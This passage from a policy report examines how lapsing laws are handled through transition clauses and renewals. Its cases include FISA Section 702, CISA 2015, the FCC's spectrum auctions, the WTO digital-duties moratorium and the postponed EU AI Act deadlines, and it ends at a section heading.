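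To work as a bargain, the export window would have needed at least two things it lacked. One was a condition based on results, such as having a key-recovery product on sale by the third renewal, instead of a plan and good faith. The other was a fallback that the government was willing to let take effect. By September 1998, the government had announced that 56-bit exports would continue without key recovery, so no company faced the consequences of missing the original deadline.

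## Writing transition clauses for activity already under way

When a temporary measure ends, some people are partway through something it governs. A company may hold an order that runs for another nine months, or a bidder may have paid for a licence that the regulator has not yet issued. The 1996 encryption rule provided for one such group by letting exporters keep servicing customers who already had 56-bit products. A transition clause provides for all the activity under way when a law expires.

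Under a general rule of US law, when a temporary statute without its own transition clause expires, people still owe any penalties or liabilities they incurred under it, and the statute counts as in force for lawsuits to enforce them. The rule does not extend licences, complete unfinished applications or preserve continuing duties, so a drafter who wants any of these has to write them into the law.

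### The clause for Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends directives to companies, which must hand over the data.

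Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the court had approved a new certification in March, and a transition clause keeps that certification in effect. The clause, in U.S. Congress's *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), settles six matters.

| Matter | What the clause provides |
|---|---|
| Existing orders | Any order, authorisation or directive "shall continue in effect" until it expires |
| The law that governs them | The expired law, until the order runs out or a court finally decides any case about it, whichever is later |
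| Disputes | Companies can still challenge a directive, and the government can still enforce it, in the same court |
| Liability | Companies that comply with a directive keep their protection from lawsuits |
| Use of the information | The old limits on using it in legal proceedings continue |
| Oversight | Reports to Congress continue until the attorney general certifies that collection has ended and that the reports are complete |

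The clause preserves whole certifications, each of which covers a programme rather than a person. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Because the court approves the method of choosing targets, agencies can presumably add new ones while the certification lasts. An exception for "existing orders" therefore kept almost the entire programme running.

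The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse. That length depended on when the court approved the certification, not on a decision by Congress. If the court had approved it the previous June, collection could have continued for only a few days after the lapse.

The order is secret, so nobody outside government can check the date against it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) relies on statements by lawmakers and congressional aides that the court approved a year of surveillance. In April the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December.

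The clause also appears to let the rules for searching stored data lapse while agencies still hold that data. In 2024 Congress wrote into Section 702 a requirement that FBI staff get approval before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. The clause keeps the limits on use in legal proceedings without an end date, but on a plain reading it keeps the search rules only until the last order expires or the last case ends. Drafters should make rules on stored data last as long as an agency keeps the data.

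### How Yahoo tested an earlier clause

Section 702's predecessor, the Protect America Act of August 2007, had a much shorter transition clause. The act let officials direct companies to assist with surveillance for up to a year. Yahoo refused, and in November 2007 the government asked the surveillance court to compel it to comply. Congress extended the act's 180-day term by only 15 days, so the act lapsed on 16 February 2008, before the court had decided the case.

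One part of the clause kept existing directives in effect until they expired, which Yahoo accepted. The other provided that surveillance under them would be "governed by the applicable provisions" of the expired law. Yahoo argued that this wording did not preserve the court's power to enforce a directive, because a court normally loses its power over pending cases when the statute granting that power ends.

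The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected Yahoo's argument in *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc*, which Georgetown Law dates to 25 April 2008. It reasoned that Congress had created the directives and the means of enforcing them as a single scheme, so the enforcement power was among the "applicable provisions". Yahoo's reading would also have had the odd result that the court could still enforce directives against companies that had obeyed before the lapse, but not against a company that had never obeyed.

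The court then refused to suspend its order while Yahoo appealed. Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt and lost the appeal on 22 August 2008, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo*. By then Congress had passed the 2008 act, which also preserved directives issued under the old law. During the appeal, the acting solicitor general wrote to the judges that Yahoo's directives would therefore run until September 2008 (Garre 2014).

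The 2008 act states much of what the court had to infer, including the court's power over disputes. It also covered the transition from the old law. If the government wanted to replace an old authorisation, it had to apply at least 30 days before that authorisation expired, where practicable. The old authorisation then stayed in effect until the court ruled on the new one, so a delayed ruling could not create a gap.

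### Whether companies could refuse in 2026

Before and after the lapse in June 2026, some lawmakers worried that companies would stop cooperating. A company might argue that it no longer had a duty to comply. It might also fear lawsuits, because customers can sue a provider that improperly discloses their communications. Opponents of a quick renewal thought supporters were exaggerating the risk of companies refusing to cooperate, to avoid a debate on reform.

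The text supports the opponents on both points. The directives remain binding, and the protection from lawsuits still applies to them. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) argues that a company has nothing to gain by refusing, because complying carries no risk of litigation and refusing brings heavy daily fines. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told NPR that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge.

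The Brennan Center goes too far in describing the legal question as "tested and resolved". The 2008 ruling interpreted a differently worded clause, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the appeal court upheld the result without addressing whether the lower court had kept its power after the lapse. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July that no court had tested the theory that the programme can continue under the 2026 certification. A company that challenged this theory in court would probably lose, but the challenge could still cause a delay.

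The Yahoo case offers only a rough guide to how long a delay might last. The court took five months to rule and blamed much of the wait on the government, which had changed its certifications without properly informing the court. The case also provides little evidence about whether a lapse encourages refusal, because Yahoo refused while the law was still in force. The Brennan Center's account wrongly places the refusal during the lapse.

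Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was "clearly" not a horrific risk, but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could have avoided. His criticism is fair, but it does not favour renewing the law unchanged, because Congress could also have avoided the risk by passing a renewal with the reforms critics wanted.

If a company did refuse, the public might not find out. Yahoo's court papers were still secret in June 2013, when it asked the court to publish them.

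### What applies when the orders run out

Once the certification expires, agencies will generally need a court order under Title I of the same act for each target. An application must identify or describe the target and set out facts showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It must also explain what information the government wants, how long the surveillance will last and how officials will protect Americans' information. Agencies would have to prepare about 3,500 applications to cover just 1% of the 2025 targets.

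Many targets would not qualify, because Section 702 does not require a target to be a foreign power's agent. The attorney general can approve some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, but mainly of channels that only foreign powers use, and only if it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways to watch them. They also suggested drafting an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An agency should do this work before the legislature votes on renewal, so that lawmakers know what would be lost in a lapse. The transition clause gave the agencies nine more months to do it.

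### Where renewal stands in December 2026

The June lapse came after the House voted on 11 June against a short extension. Privacy-minded members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) lists three available reform bills, and the privacy group blamed Republican leaders for refusing votes on such reforms. Many Democrats who normally support the programme opposed the extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. On 17 June Trump said he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill.

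Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and the new Congress will be more favourable to reform, so supporters of the programme want to renew it before that Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that otherwise "a very different 702" would pass in the first quarter of 2027. Democratic senator Ron Wyden opposes a renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to winning those reforms.

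The defence bill is itself contested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, it passed the House by 216 votes to 212 in July, and the House arranged to add the election bill to the text it sent to the Senate. On 12 November more than 25 civil-society groups objected to adding Section 702 during the final negotiations between the chambers. Negotiators had not settled whether to add it by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported no decision when it appeared on 4 December.

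### Section 215 and the open investigation

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which helped the FBI obtain business records for intelligence and terrorism investigations, lapsed on 15 March 2020. Both chambers passed renewal bills that spring but never agreed on one text. The section's transition clause covered more than orders already issued. The 2015 version, quoted in emptywheel's *Yes, the Government Does Spy Under Grandfathered Approvals*, kept the old provisions in effect for any particular foreign intelligence investigation that began before the end date, and for any offence that began or occurred by then. The same exception applied in 2020 with a later date.

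Under this wording, the FBI could seek new orders after the lapse if the investigation had begun before it. An investigation into a large terrorist group can stay open for many years, so the exception may have no practical end. For investigations that began later, the FBI had to rely on a narrower law from before 2001, which covered records from only a few kinds of business, such as hotels, storage facilities and car-rental firms.

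An exception for open investigations is reasonable because an agent halfway through a case should not lose the means to finish it. But it also gives officials a reason to treat a new lead as part of an old case, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do. A drafter who includes the exception could require officials to register open investigations on the day the rule expires, and limit it to those on the register.

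### Chemical plants without a clause

The chemical-security programme had no comparable clause, so its lapse in 2023 immediately released plants from security plans that CISA had already approved. CISA says that before the lapse it carried out about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found at least one security gap. Plants submitted roughly 9,000 names a month for checks against the terrorist watchlist. At those rates, the 40 months to December 2026 would have brought about 6,400 inspections and 360,000 checks.

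CISA still offers plants voluntary advice and site visits, but Congress has not revived the programme.

A transition clause could have kept each approved plan binding until its next scheduled review, and let CISA keep inspecting the plant and finish checking names it had already received. It would have helped less each year, because plants hire new staff and companies start using dangerous chemicals at sites that never had a plan. Under the programme, a site that acquired more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to report it within 60 days. A clause limited to existing plans would not have covered a new site, so such a safety rule also needs renewal or a permanent fallback.

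The programme's expiry also left it unclear whether plants' security plans would stay secret. The plans describe exactly where a site is weak, and the programme's statute had protected plants' security information from public disclosure. An open-records request for the plans could raise the same question as EFF's request for export-licence records. Other exemptions might keep them secret, but plant owners had no legal guarantee of this.

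### Spectrum licences that nobody could issue

Since 1993 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned rights to use radio frequencies (spectrum). Congress set an end date for this power and extended it several times, but the power lapsed for the first time on 9 March 2023. The expiry provision ended the commission's authority to *grant* a licence under the auction law, which is the last step of a sale.

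The lapse hurt companies that had won licences but not yet received them. T-Mobile had won more than 7,000 mobile broadband licences for about $304 million in an auction that closed in August 2022. The commission had not issued them when its authority ended, and concluded that it no longer could. T-Mobile had paid for spectrum it could not use, and its customers in mostly rural areas had to wait for better coverage. Licences the commission had issued before the lapse stayed valid.

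Congress fixed this problem separately with the 5G SALE Act, which became law on 19 December 2023 and gave the commission 90 days to process applications from that auction as if its authority had not lapsed. The commission granted T-Mobile's licences on 29 February 2024, almost a year after the lapse. Congress did not restore the commission's general power to hold auctions until 4 July 2025, in a large tax and spending law.

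One sentence in the original statute could have prevented the delay: "The commission may grant a licence to a winning bidder in any auction that closed before the expiry date." Congress would not have had to settle its dispute over future auctions first. Drafters tend to think of an end date as stopping new activity, so they should check whether it also stops the last step of a process that started long before.

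### Does a generous clause remove the pressure to renew?

One objection to generous transition clauses is that they give lawmakers a reason to put off the decision a sunset is supposed to force. Section 702 is evidence for this. Before the lapse, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily security briefing depended on the programme. A month after the lapse, Congress had moved on to other bills. Roll Call attributed the lost urgency partly to continued collection. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, said, "It's not really dark."

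But pressure to renew a law quickly may not lead legislators to review it. If surveillance had stopped on 12 June, reformers might have had to accept an unchanged law within days. The transition clause made it easier for them to hold out for a warrant requirement. It also weakened their position, because the government kept its powers without conceding anything. Until March 2027, agencies can keep searching Americans' communications under the rules that critics wanted to change.

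The cases without a transition clause offer little evidence that a hard stop leads to a decision. The chemical programme ended at once, and Congress has not renewed it in more than three years. Spectrum auctions stopped for almost 28 months, even though they raise money for the Treasury. A sudden stop puts pressure on the people who depend on a measure, but they may have little influence over the legislators blocking its renewal.

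The objection is stronger when the continued authority has no end, as with the emergency powers that sustained US export controls for 17 years. Section 702's certification has an expiry date, and Himes expects Congress to pass a new law in the quarter when the certification expires.

A drafter can limit the delay by treating past and future conduct differently. Companies that obeyed a law should keep their legal protection permanently, because exposing them to lawsuits would punish them for a legislature's failure to act. The US law on sharing cyber-threat data preserves this protection for information shared before the law expires. Powers still in use can continue for a limited time. The 2008 act let existing authorisations for certain surveillance of Americans abroad continue until they expired or until 90 days after the act passed, whichever came first.

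A 90-day limit on Section 702 would have ended collection by 10 September 2026, forcing a decision before the elections but increasing the risk of a gap. That risk may be acceptable for a surveillance power with influential supporters, but it is not worth taking for a safety rule like the chemical programme, where a longer period is safer.

### A checklist for the clause

A drafter can start with the people who will be partway through something on the end date, and then check that the clause answers each of these points:

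1. **What survives.** Name the orders, licences, plans or investigations that continue, and state whether anyone may extend them or add new targets, sites or people.
2. **Unfinished applications.** Let the agency complete any application or sale for which the applicant has met the requirements.
3. **Governing law.** Keep the old law in force for whatever survives, including its penalties, until the last order ends and the courts have decided the last case.
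4. **Courts and appeals.** Name the court that can hear disputes and the route of appeal, so that nobody files in the wrong court as Micei did.
5. **Liability.** Protect people for what they did in reliance on the law, with no end date.
6. **Information.** Keep limits on secrecy, searches and use for as long as the government holds the data.
7. **Oversight.** Continue inspections and reports, and pay for the staff who do them.
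8. **The final date.** Set an outer limit for continuing powers and publish it, even if the orders themselves are secret.
9. **Handover.** If a successor rule exists, let holders apply before their old authorisation ends, and keep the old one in force until somebody decides the application.

An agency can test a draft transition clause by picking ten current cases, including an almost complete application and a dispute already in court, and writing down what would happen to each the day after expiry. This will catch problems that a general reading misses. The FCC could have done this in the autumn of 2022, when the auction had closed and thousands of licences were waiting for its approval.

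## Renewing in time and repairing a lapse

A transition clause matters only if a renewal comes late, and renewals can come late even when almost nobody opposes the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has wide support in both parties, but Congress has let it lapse twice and revived it twice since its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

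The act encourages companies to share signs of cyber-attacks, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government and with each other. Sharing is voluntary, and the act protects companies that do it from several kinds of legal risk. People often call it CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA.

### Two lapses in four months

| Date | What happened | New end date |
|---|---|---|
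| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended, and a government shutdown began the next day | None |
| 12 November 2025 | The bill that ended the shutdown revived the act | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The act lapsed again | None |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law revived the act and backdated the renewal to 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill extended the act before it could lapse | 11 December 2026 |

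The first lapse lasted 43 days and the second lasted four. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the latest extension in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Supporters now hope to attach a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defence bill. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the bill's negotiators to include it (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version contains the renewal, but the Senate version does not. Relying on the defence bill is risky this year because members are also fighting over whether it should include Section 702 and an unrelated election bill.

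### Why a popular law kept missing its date

In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to renew the act through 2035. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date, and the Trump administration's senior cyber officials have asked for an extension without changes. None of this has been enough, because Senator Rand Paul chairs the Senate committee that handles the act. He cancelled a meeting at which, according to Peters, the committee was expected to take up a renewal.

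Paul wants the renewal to include a free speech amendment. In an interview for Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said it would stop the government from restricting speech by sending the FBI to threaten social media companies. He objects to efforts by the agency CISA under President Biden to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that these efforts infringed free speech and said they had ended anyway. Peters accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency.

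Paul can reasonably answer that even if the work has stopped, a later administration could restart it unless a statute forbids it. An expiring law is also one of the few occasions when a senator can force colleagues to consider such a ban. But the amendment concerns officials' contacts with social media companies, while the act concerns technical data about attacks. In the dispute over Section 702, by contrast, reformers want to change the power that is expiring. Companies that share threat data cannot settle Paul's dispute, yet they lose their protection if it continues.

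With the committee route blocked, supporters put the act into spending bills, which Congress has to pass to keep the government open. This has worked three times, while separate bills to renew the act have not reached a vote in either chamber. But the act then expires on the same day as the government's funding, so a budget dispute can make it lapse. This happened in autumn 2025, although the shutdown had nothing to do with cyber-security.

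Short extensions also preserve the old text. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out that the act's definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems or devices such as home routers, both of which attackers now target. They do not specifically address AI either. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat data, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could probably cover much of what companies need for AI. He would still like them to mention distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. Daniel suggests renewing the act unchanged for a medium term to give lawmakers time to update the definitions. A ten-year renewal would give companies more certainty, but might remove the pressure to make those updates.

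Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the committee chair in January 2027. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his plain ten-year extension. These changes make a long renewal more likely next year, but they come too late for the 11 December deadline.

### What companies lost

The act did more than protect companies from lawsuits. When it lapsed, companies lost:

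- express permission to monitor their own networks, and those of partners who agreed, and to take defensive measures;
- protection from civil lawsuits over monitoring and sharing;
- an exemption from antitrust law, which matters when competitors exchange information;
- assurance that sharing a document with the government would not waive legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' advice to clients confidential;
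- an exemption from federal and state disclosure laws for the data they shared;
- priority over conflicting state laws.

The act's requirement that companies remove personal information lapsed with the rest, so people whose data might be in the shared material lost that protection too. Other privacy laws still applied, but companies no longer had a single federal rule on what they had to remove.

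Companies could still legally share cyber threat information after CISA 2015 lapsed. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025) advised clients to take more care, especially when sharing with other companies. It recommended involving lawyers and compliance staff, recording the reasons for sharing, using legal privilege where possible and reviewing existing agreements. Companies working in several countries also needed to check foreign privacy laws. The firm warned clients not to assume that the same protections would return, because Congress might add new conditions when it revived the act.

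This advice is sensible, but it delays warnings that need to go out quickly. A security analyst who used to send a warning within minutes may have to wait for a lawyer to read it. A large bank can keep a lawyer on call for this, but a small water utility may find it easier not to share warnings.

### How much sharing fell

There is little evidence that the lapses caused a large fall in sharing. Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members were the companies least likely to stop, because they had already set up their systems and agreements. The lapses were most likely to deter companies that had never joined a sharing group, and few people would notice their absence.

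The number of public warnings is a poor measure as well. Daniel reported fewer alerts from the agency CISA over the same period, but attributed this to staff and budget cuts. A comparison of alerts before and after September 2025 would therefore reflect those cuts as well as the lapse.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the market for cyber-security services "may collapse" without the act's authorisations, because one company often monitors another's network. No such collapse appears to have happened during the 47-day lapse. This is only weak evidence that the market would survive a longer one, because companies had good reason to expect Congress to act soon. The government's automated system for exchanging threat data might survive a long lapse, because the Department of Homeland Security was building it under other powers before the act passed.

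Supporters of the act point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telecoms networks. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with enabling a stronger response, and quotes an FBI official who praised telecoms companies for inviting in the bureau's technical teams. The quotation shows that cooperation helped, but not that companies would have refused to cooperate without the act.

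### What a backdated renewal can repair

The February 2026 law was a retroactive renewal. It renewed the act from its original expiry date, so the protections now cover both lapses.

Suppose a company discovered on 10 October 2025 that criminals were using a particular server to attack banks. If it warned the banks that day, it had no protection under the act until the February law granted it retroactively. If it withheld the warning on its lawyers' advice, the banks never received it, and by February the criminals had probably moved to another server. Backdating protects companies that took the legal risk of sharing, but it cannot help anyone who needed data that other companies withheld.

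If Congress has backdated a renewal before, companies may be more willing to keep sharing during a later lapse. In an invented example, a company expects sharing a warning without protection to lead to $5,000 in legal costs. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Congress will backdate the next renewal, the expected cost falls to $1,000. That can still be enough to deter the company, because most of the benefit of a warning goes to other companies.

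The value of backdating also depends on what the expired measure did.

| What the measure did | What backdating can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Little, beyond restoring the ban for the future | Harm already done; in the US, it cannot make past lawful conduct a crime |
| Permitted conduct that another law restricts | The legal position of people who carried on | Activity that stopped |
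| Gave an agency power to enforce duties | Doubts about decisions that officials took during the lapse | Inspections that never took place |
| Protected people from legal liability | The exposure of people who acted without protection | Decisions not to act |

Backdating works best for legal protections, as the export-control cases show. Congress's retroactive renewal of the Export Administration Act in 2000 helped the Commerce Department keep licence records secret, but it could not have recovered records the department had already released. The EU did not backdate its message-scanning exemption in July 2026, so companies that scanned during the gap remain legally exposed.

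A legislature can also cover a short lapse in advance. A transition clause could extend the cyber act's protections to anything a company shares within 12 months after the end date. A security analyst would then know the legal position when deciding whether to share information, which a later renewal cannot ensure.

### The moratorium on digital customs duties

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members, and any one of them can block a decision. In May 1998 its members agreed to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as downloaded software and films. This moratorium was temporary, so members had to renew it at ministerial conferences, which take place about every two years.

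The moratorium lapsed twice in its early years, after conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other issues. Ministers backdated the first renewal in 2001, and members renewed the moratorium again in August 2004, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026). The lapses did little damage because no member charged duties during them.

Renewing the moratorium became harder as digital trade grew. In 2022 a group of developing countries including India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal. Members then agreed on a firm end date for the first time, but allowed ministers or the WTO's General Council, which meets between ministerial conferences, to extend it. In 2024 they agreed that the moratorium would end at the next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. This time they did not mention renewal in the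 text.

That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States had proposed a permanent moratorium, then offered to accept one lasting until the end of 2030, with a review after four years. It argued that businesses needed a longer period to plan. Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two years. India and South Africa, which had earlier demanded that the moratorium end, no longer insisted on it. The moratorium expired because the two sides that wanted renewal had not agreed on its length when the talks ran out of time early on 30 March.

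Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, said of Brazil and the United States, "They need more time and we didn't have the time here" (Malheiros 2026, *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal on e-commerce duties*). Time was short partly because the 2024 wording ended the moratorium at the same meeting that had to renew it. An expiry date six months after the conference would have let the negotiators return to Geneva with the moratorium still in force. Even that might not have been enough. Türkiye dropped its opposition in May, but according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, the General Council's October meeting still produced no decision on the moratorium.

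A late agreement was less likely because most of the people with authority to compromise had already gone home. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) quotes a paper in which Cameroon, the host, complained that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decisions begin.

### Who gained and who lost

Governments regained the freedom to charge customs duties on digital imports. How much this matters depends on what the moratorium covered, and members never agreed on that. India and South Africa argued that it protected only the transmission, so a government could still charge duties on the content, such as a film. Others thought it covered the content too.

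The estimates of lost revenue reflect that disagreement. *Online Tariffs?* (Amon and Krummenacher, 2024) cites a UN trade body study that put developing countries' losses at up to $10 billion a year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated about $280 million for the whole world. Neither figure shows what a government would collect in practice. To charge duty on a download, customs officials must decide what it is worth, where it came from and when it crossed the border. Indonesia created a customs category for digital goods in 2018 but kept the duty at zero, and has since promised the United States it will abolish the category.

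Supporters also see duties as a way to protect young digital companies from large foreign ones. A sales tax cannot easily do this, because it usually falls on local and foreign sellers alike. Opponents reply that duties would raise costs for local businesses that depend on foreign software, and that only countries with large markets could build up protected companies. Jose expects few governments to impose duties soon, so for now the gains and losses are mostly potential.

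Businesses lost a single worldwide rule, but other commitments preserve much of the protection. Amon and Krummenacher cite a study that found 105 regional trade agreements with an e-commerce chapter, all but five of which include a promise not to charge these duties. During the Yaoundé conference, 67 WTO members agreed to apply an e-commerce agreement among themselves on an interim basis. PwC puts their share of global trade at about 70 percent. A second group of 23 members promised not to charge each other the duties from 8 May.

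For governments that join, the e-commerce agreement is stricter than the old moratorium because it covers the content as well as the transmission and its promise is meant to be permanent. Other governments have blocked it from becoming an official WTO agreement. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States disputes the director-general's authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the signed documents, while the EU defends that authority.

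The United States has other ways to get what it wanted. Jose cites an analysis of recent US deals with nine trading partners, which found that the United States sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Small countries have less power to resist such demands, and their companies have fewer staff to work out which of many overlapping agreements applies to a sale.

The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The General Council can act sooner, but if members wait for the conference, the lapse will last about two years, like the one after the Seattle conference.

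### A renewal calendar

Both cases suggest that an expiry date should not fall on the last day of a budget or at the end of the meeting that has to approve the renewal. In the US, it should also leave enough time to pass the renewal within a single two-year Congress, because unfinished bills die when a Congress ends.

For a US law, 31 March 2030 would meet these tests. The Congress that begins in January 2029 would have almost 15 months to act, the government's financial year ends six months later, and the next election is in November 2030. Working backwards gives this calendar:

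| Date | Time before expiry | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2030 | None | The law expires unless Congress has renewed it |
| 1 March 2030 | One month | The responsible agency tells people which rules will apply from 1 April |
| 31 January 2030 | Two months | If the full renewal is stuck, both chambers pass one short extension in a bill of its own |
| 30 November 2029 | Four months | The second chamber votes |
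| 30 September 2029 | Six months | The first chamber votes |
| 30 June 2029 | Nine months | The committees vote, and members with objections publish the amendments they want |
| 31 March 2029 | One year | Sponsors introduce the bill, and the agency publishes its reading of the fallback law |
| 30 September 2028 | 18 months | An evaluator reports on how the law has worked and which definitions need updating |
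| 31 March 2028 | Two years | The evaluator starts collecting the last year's data in a set format |

The June deadline matters most, because it shows whether an objection concerns the law itself. If it does, negotiators have nine months to find a compromise. If it concerns something else, party leaders can offer a separate vote on it or plan to bypass the committee. In October 2026, by contrast, Paul said his amendment was more than two years old, and his talks with Peters had produced no agreement.

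The short extension in January should change only the end date, and the new date should avoid the budget deadline. The sponsors should allow only one such extension, since a series of them would postpone the evaluation's recommendations indefinitely. They should also have a backdated renewal drafted before March in case the act lapses. It can be a single sentence, such as "This act applies as if it had remained in force since 31 March 2030."

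Even with a renewal calendar, a committee chair can decline to hold a vote. The original law could let any member bring a plain extension to the floor, for a vote with limited debate, if a committee has not acted by the June deadline. Congress has used similar fast-track procedures for trade agreements. Each chamber can change its own rules, so a majority could remove this guarantee, but only by an open vote.

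## Setting start and end dates in AI laws

Most AI laws have no end date, so lawmakers have argued mainly about when the laws should take effect. A delayed start can leave a gap in coverage, as a lapse can. Since 2025, the European Union and Colorado have postponed the main duties their AI laws place on companies that supply or use AI. The US federal government has tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, at first for a fixed period.

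### The EU's staged start

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The heaviest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating people for loans. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices. Suppliers of both must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and let a person oversee the system.

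European Union lawmakers postponed those duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) give the current dates.

| Date | What begins | Change made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | None |
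| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose AI models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and most other provisions | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a regulatory sandbox | Moved from August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Moved from August 2026 |
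| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Moved from August 2027 |

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the act, which is much easier than interpreting the act's general wording. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Many member states had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules.

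The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. If lawmakers had needed another two weeks, companies would have had to meet those duties with no finished standards to follow.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) originally proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped this condition and made the two latest dates the fixed start dates. This gives companies firm dates to plan for but removes the chance of an earlier start, which was probably small because the standards were arriving slowly.

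The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo mainly objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a new date does not fix. The amending law did make some substantive changes, including to the definition of a safety component, but it does not provide for the standards being late again. Only a non-binding recital says the Commission should have support ready "in due time". Companies that expect another postponement have a reason to delay their preparations, which will add to the pressure to postpone again.

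### What applies until the high-risk duties begin

Even before December 2027, EU data-protection law applies to high-risk systems that process personal data, and it restricts fully automated decisions. Equality law forbids discrimination in hiring, whatever method the employer uses to choose candidates. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission describes existing legislation as providing "some protection" but as "insufficient" for the problems AI may bring.

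The gap is mainly in prevention. A job applicant rejected by biased software can already complain or sue, but may never learn that the software was biased. No EU rule yet requires the supplier to check its training data for bias or to design the software so that a recruiter can overrule it.

Lawmakers moved machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the act's direct reach and required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules. To avoid another "legal gap", in the amending law's words, these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the act's duties for other products begin. But if the Commission misses that date, the act's duties do not return for machinery, and only the general machinery safety rules will apply. Lawmakers could have prevented this by adding a sentence that kept the act in force for machinery until the new requirements were ready.

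### Systems already on the market

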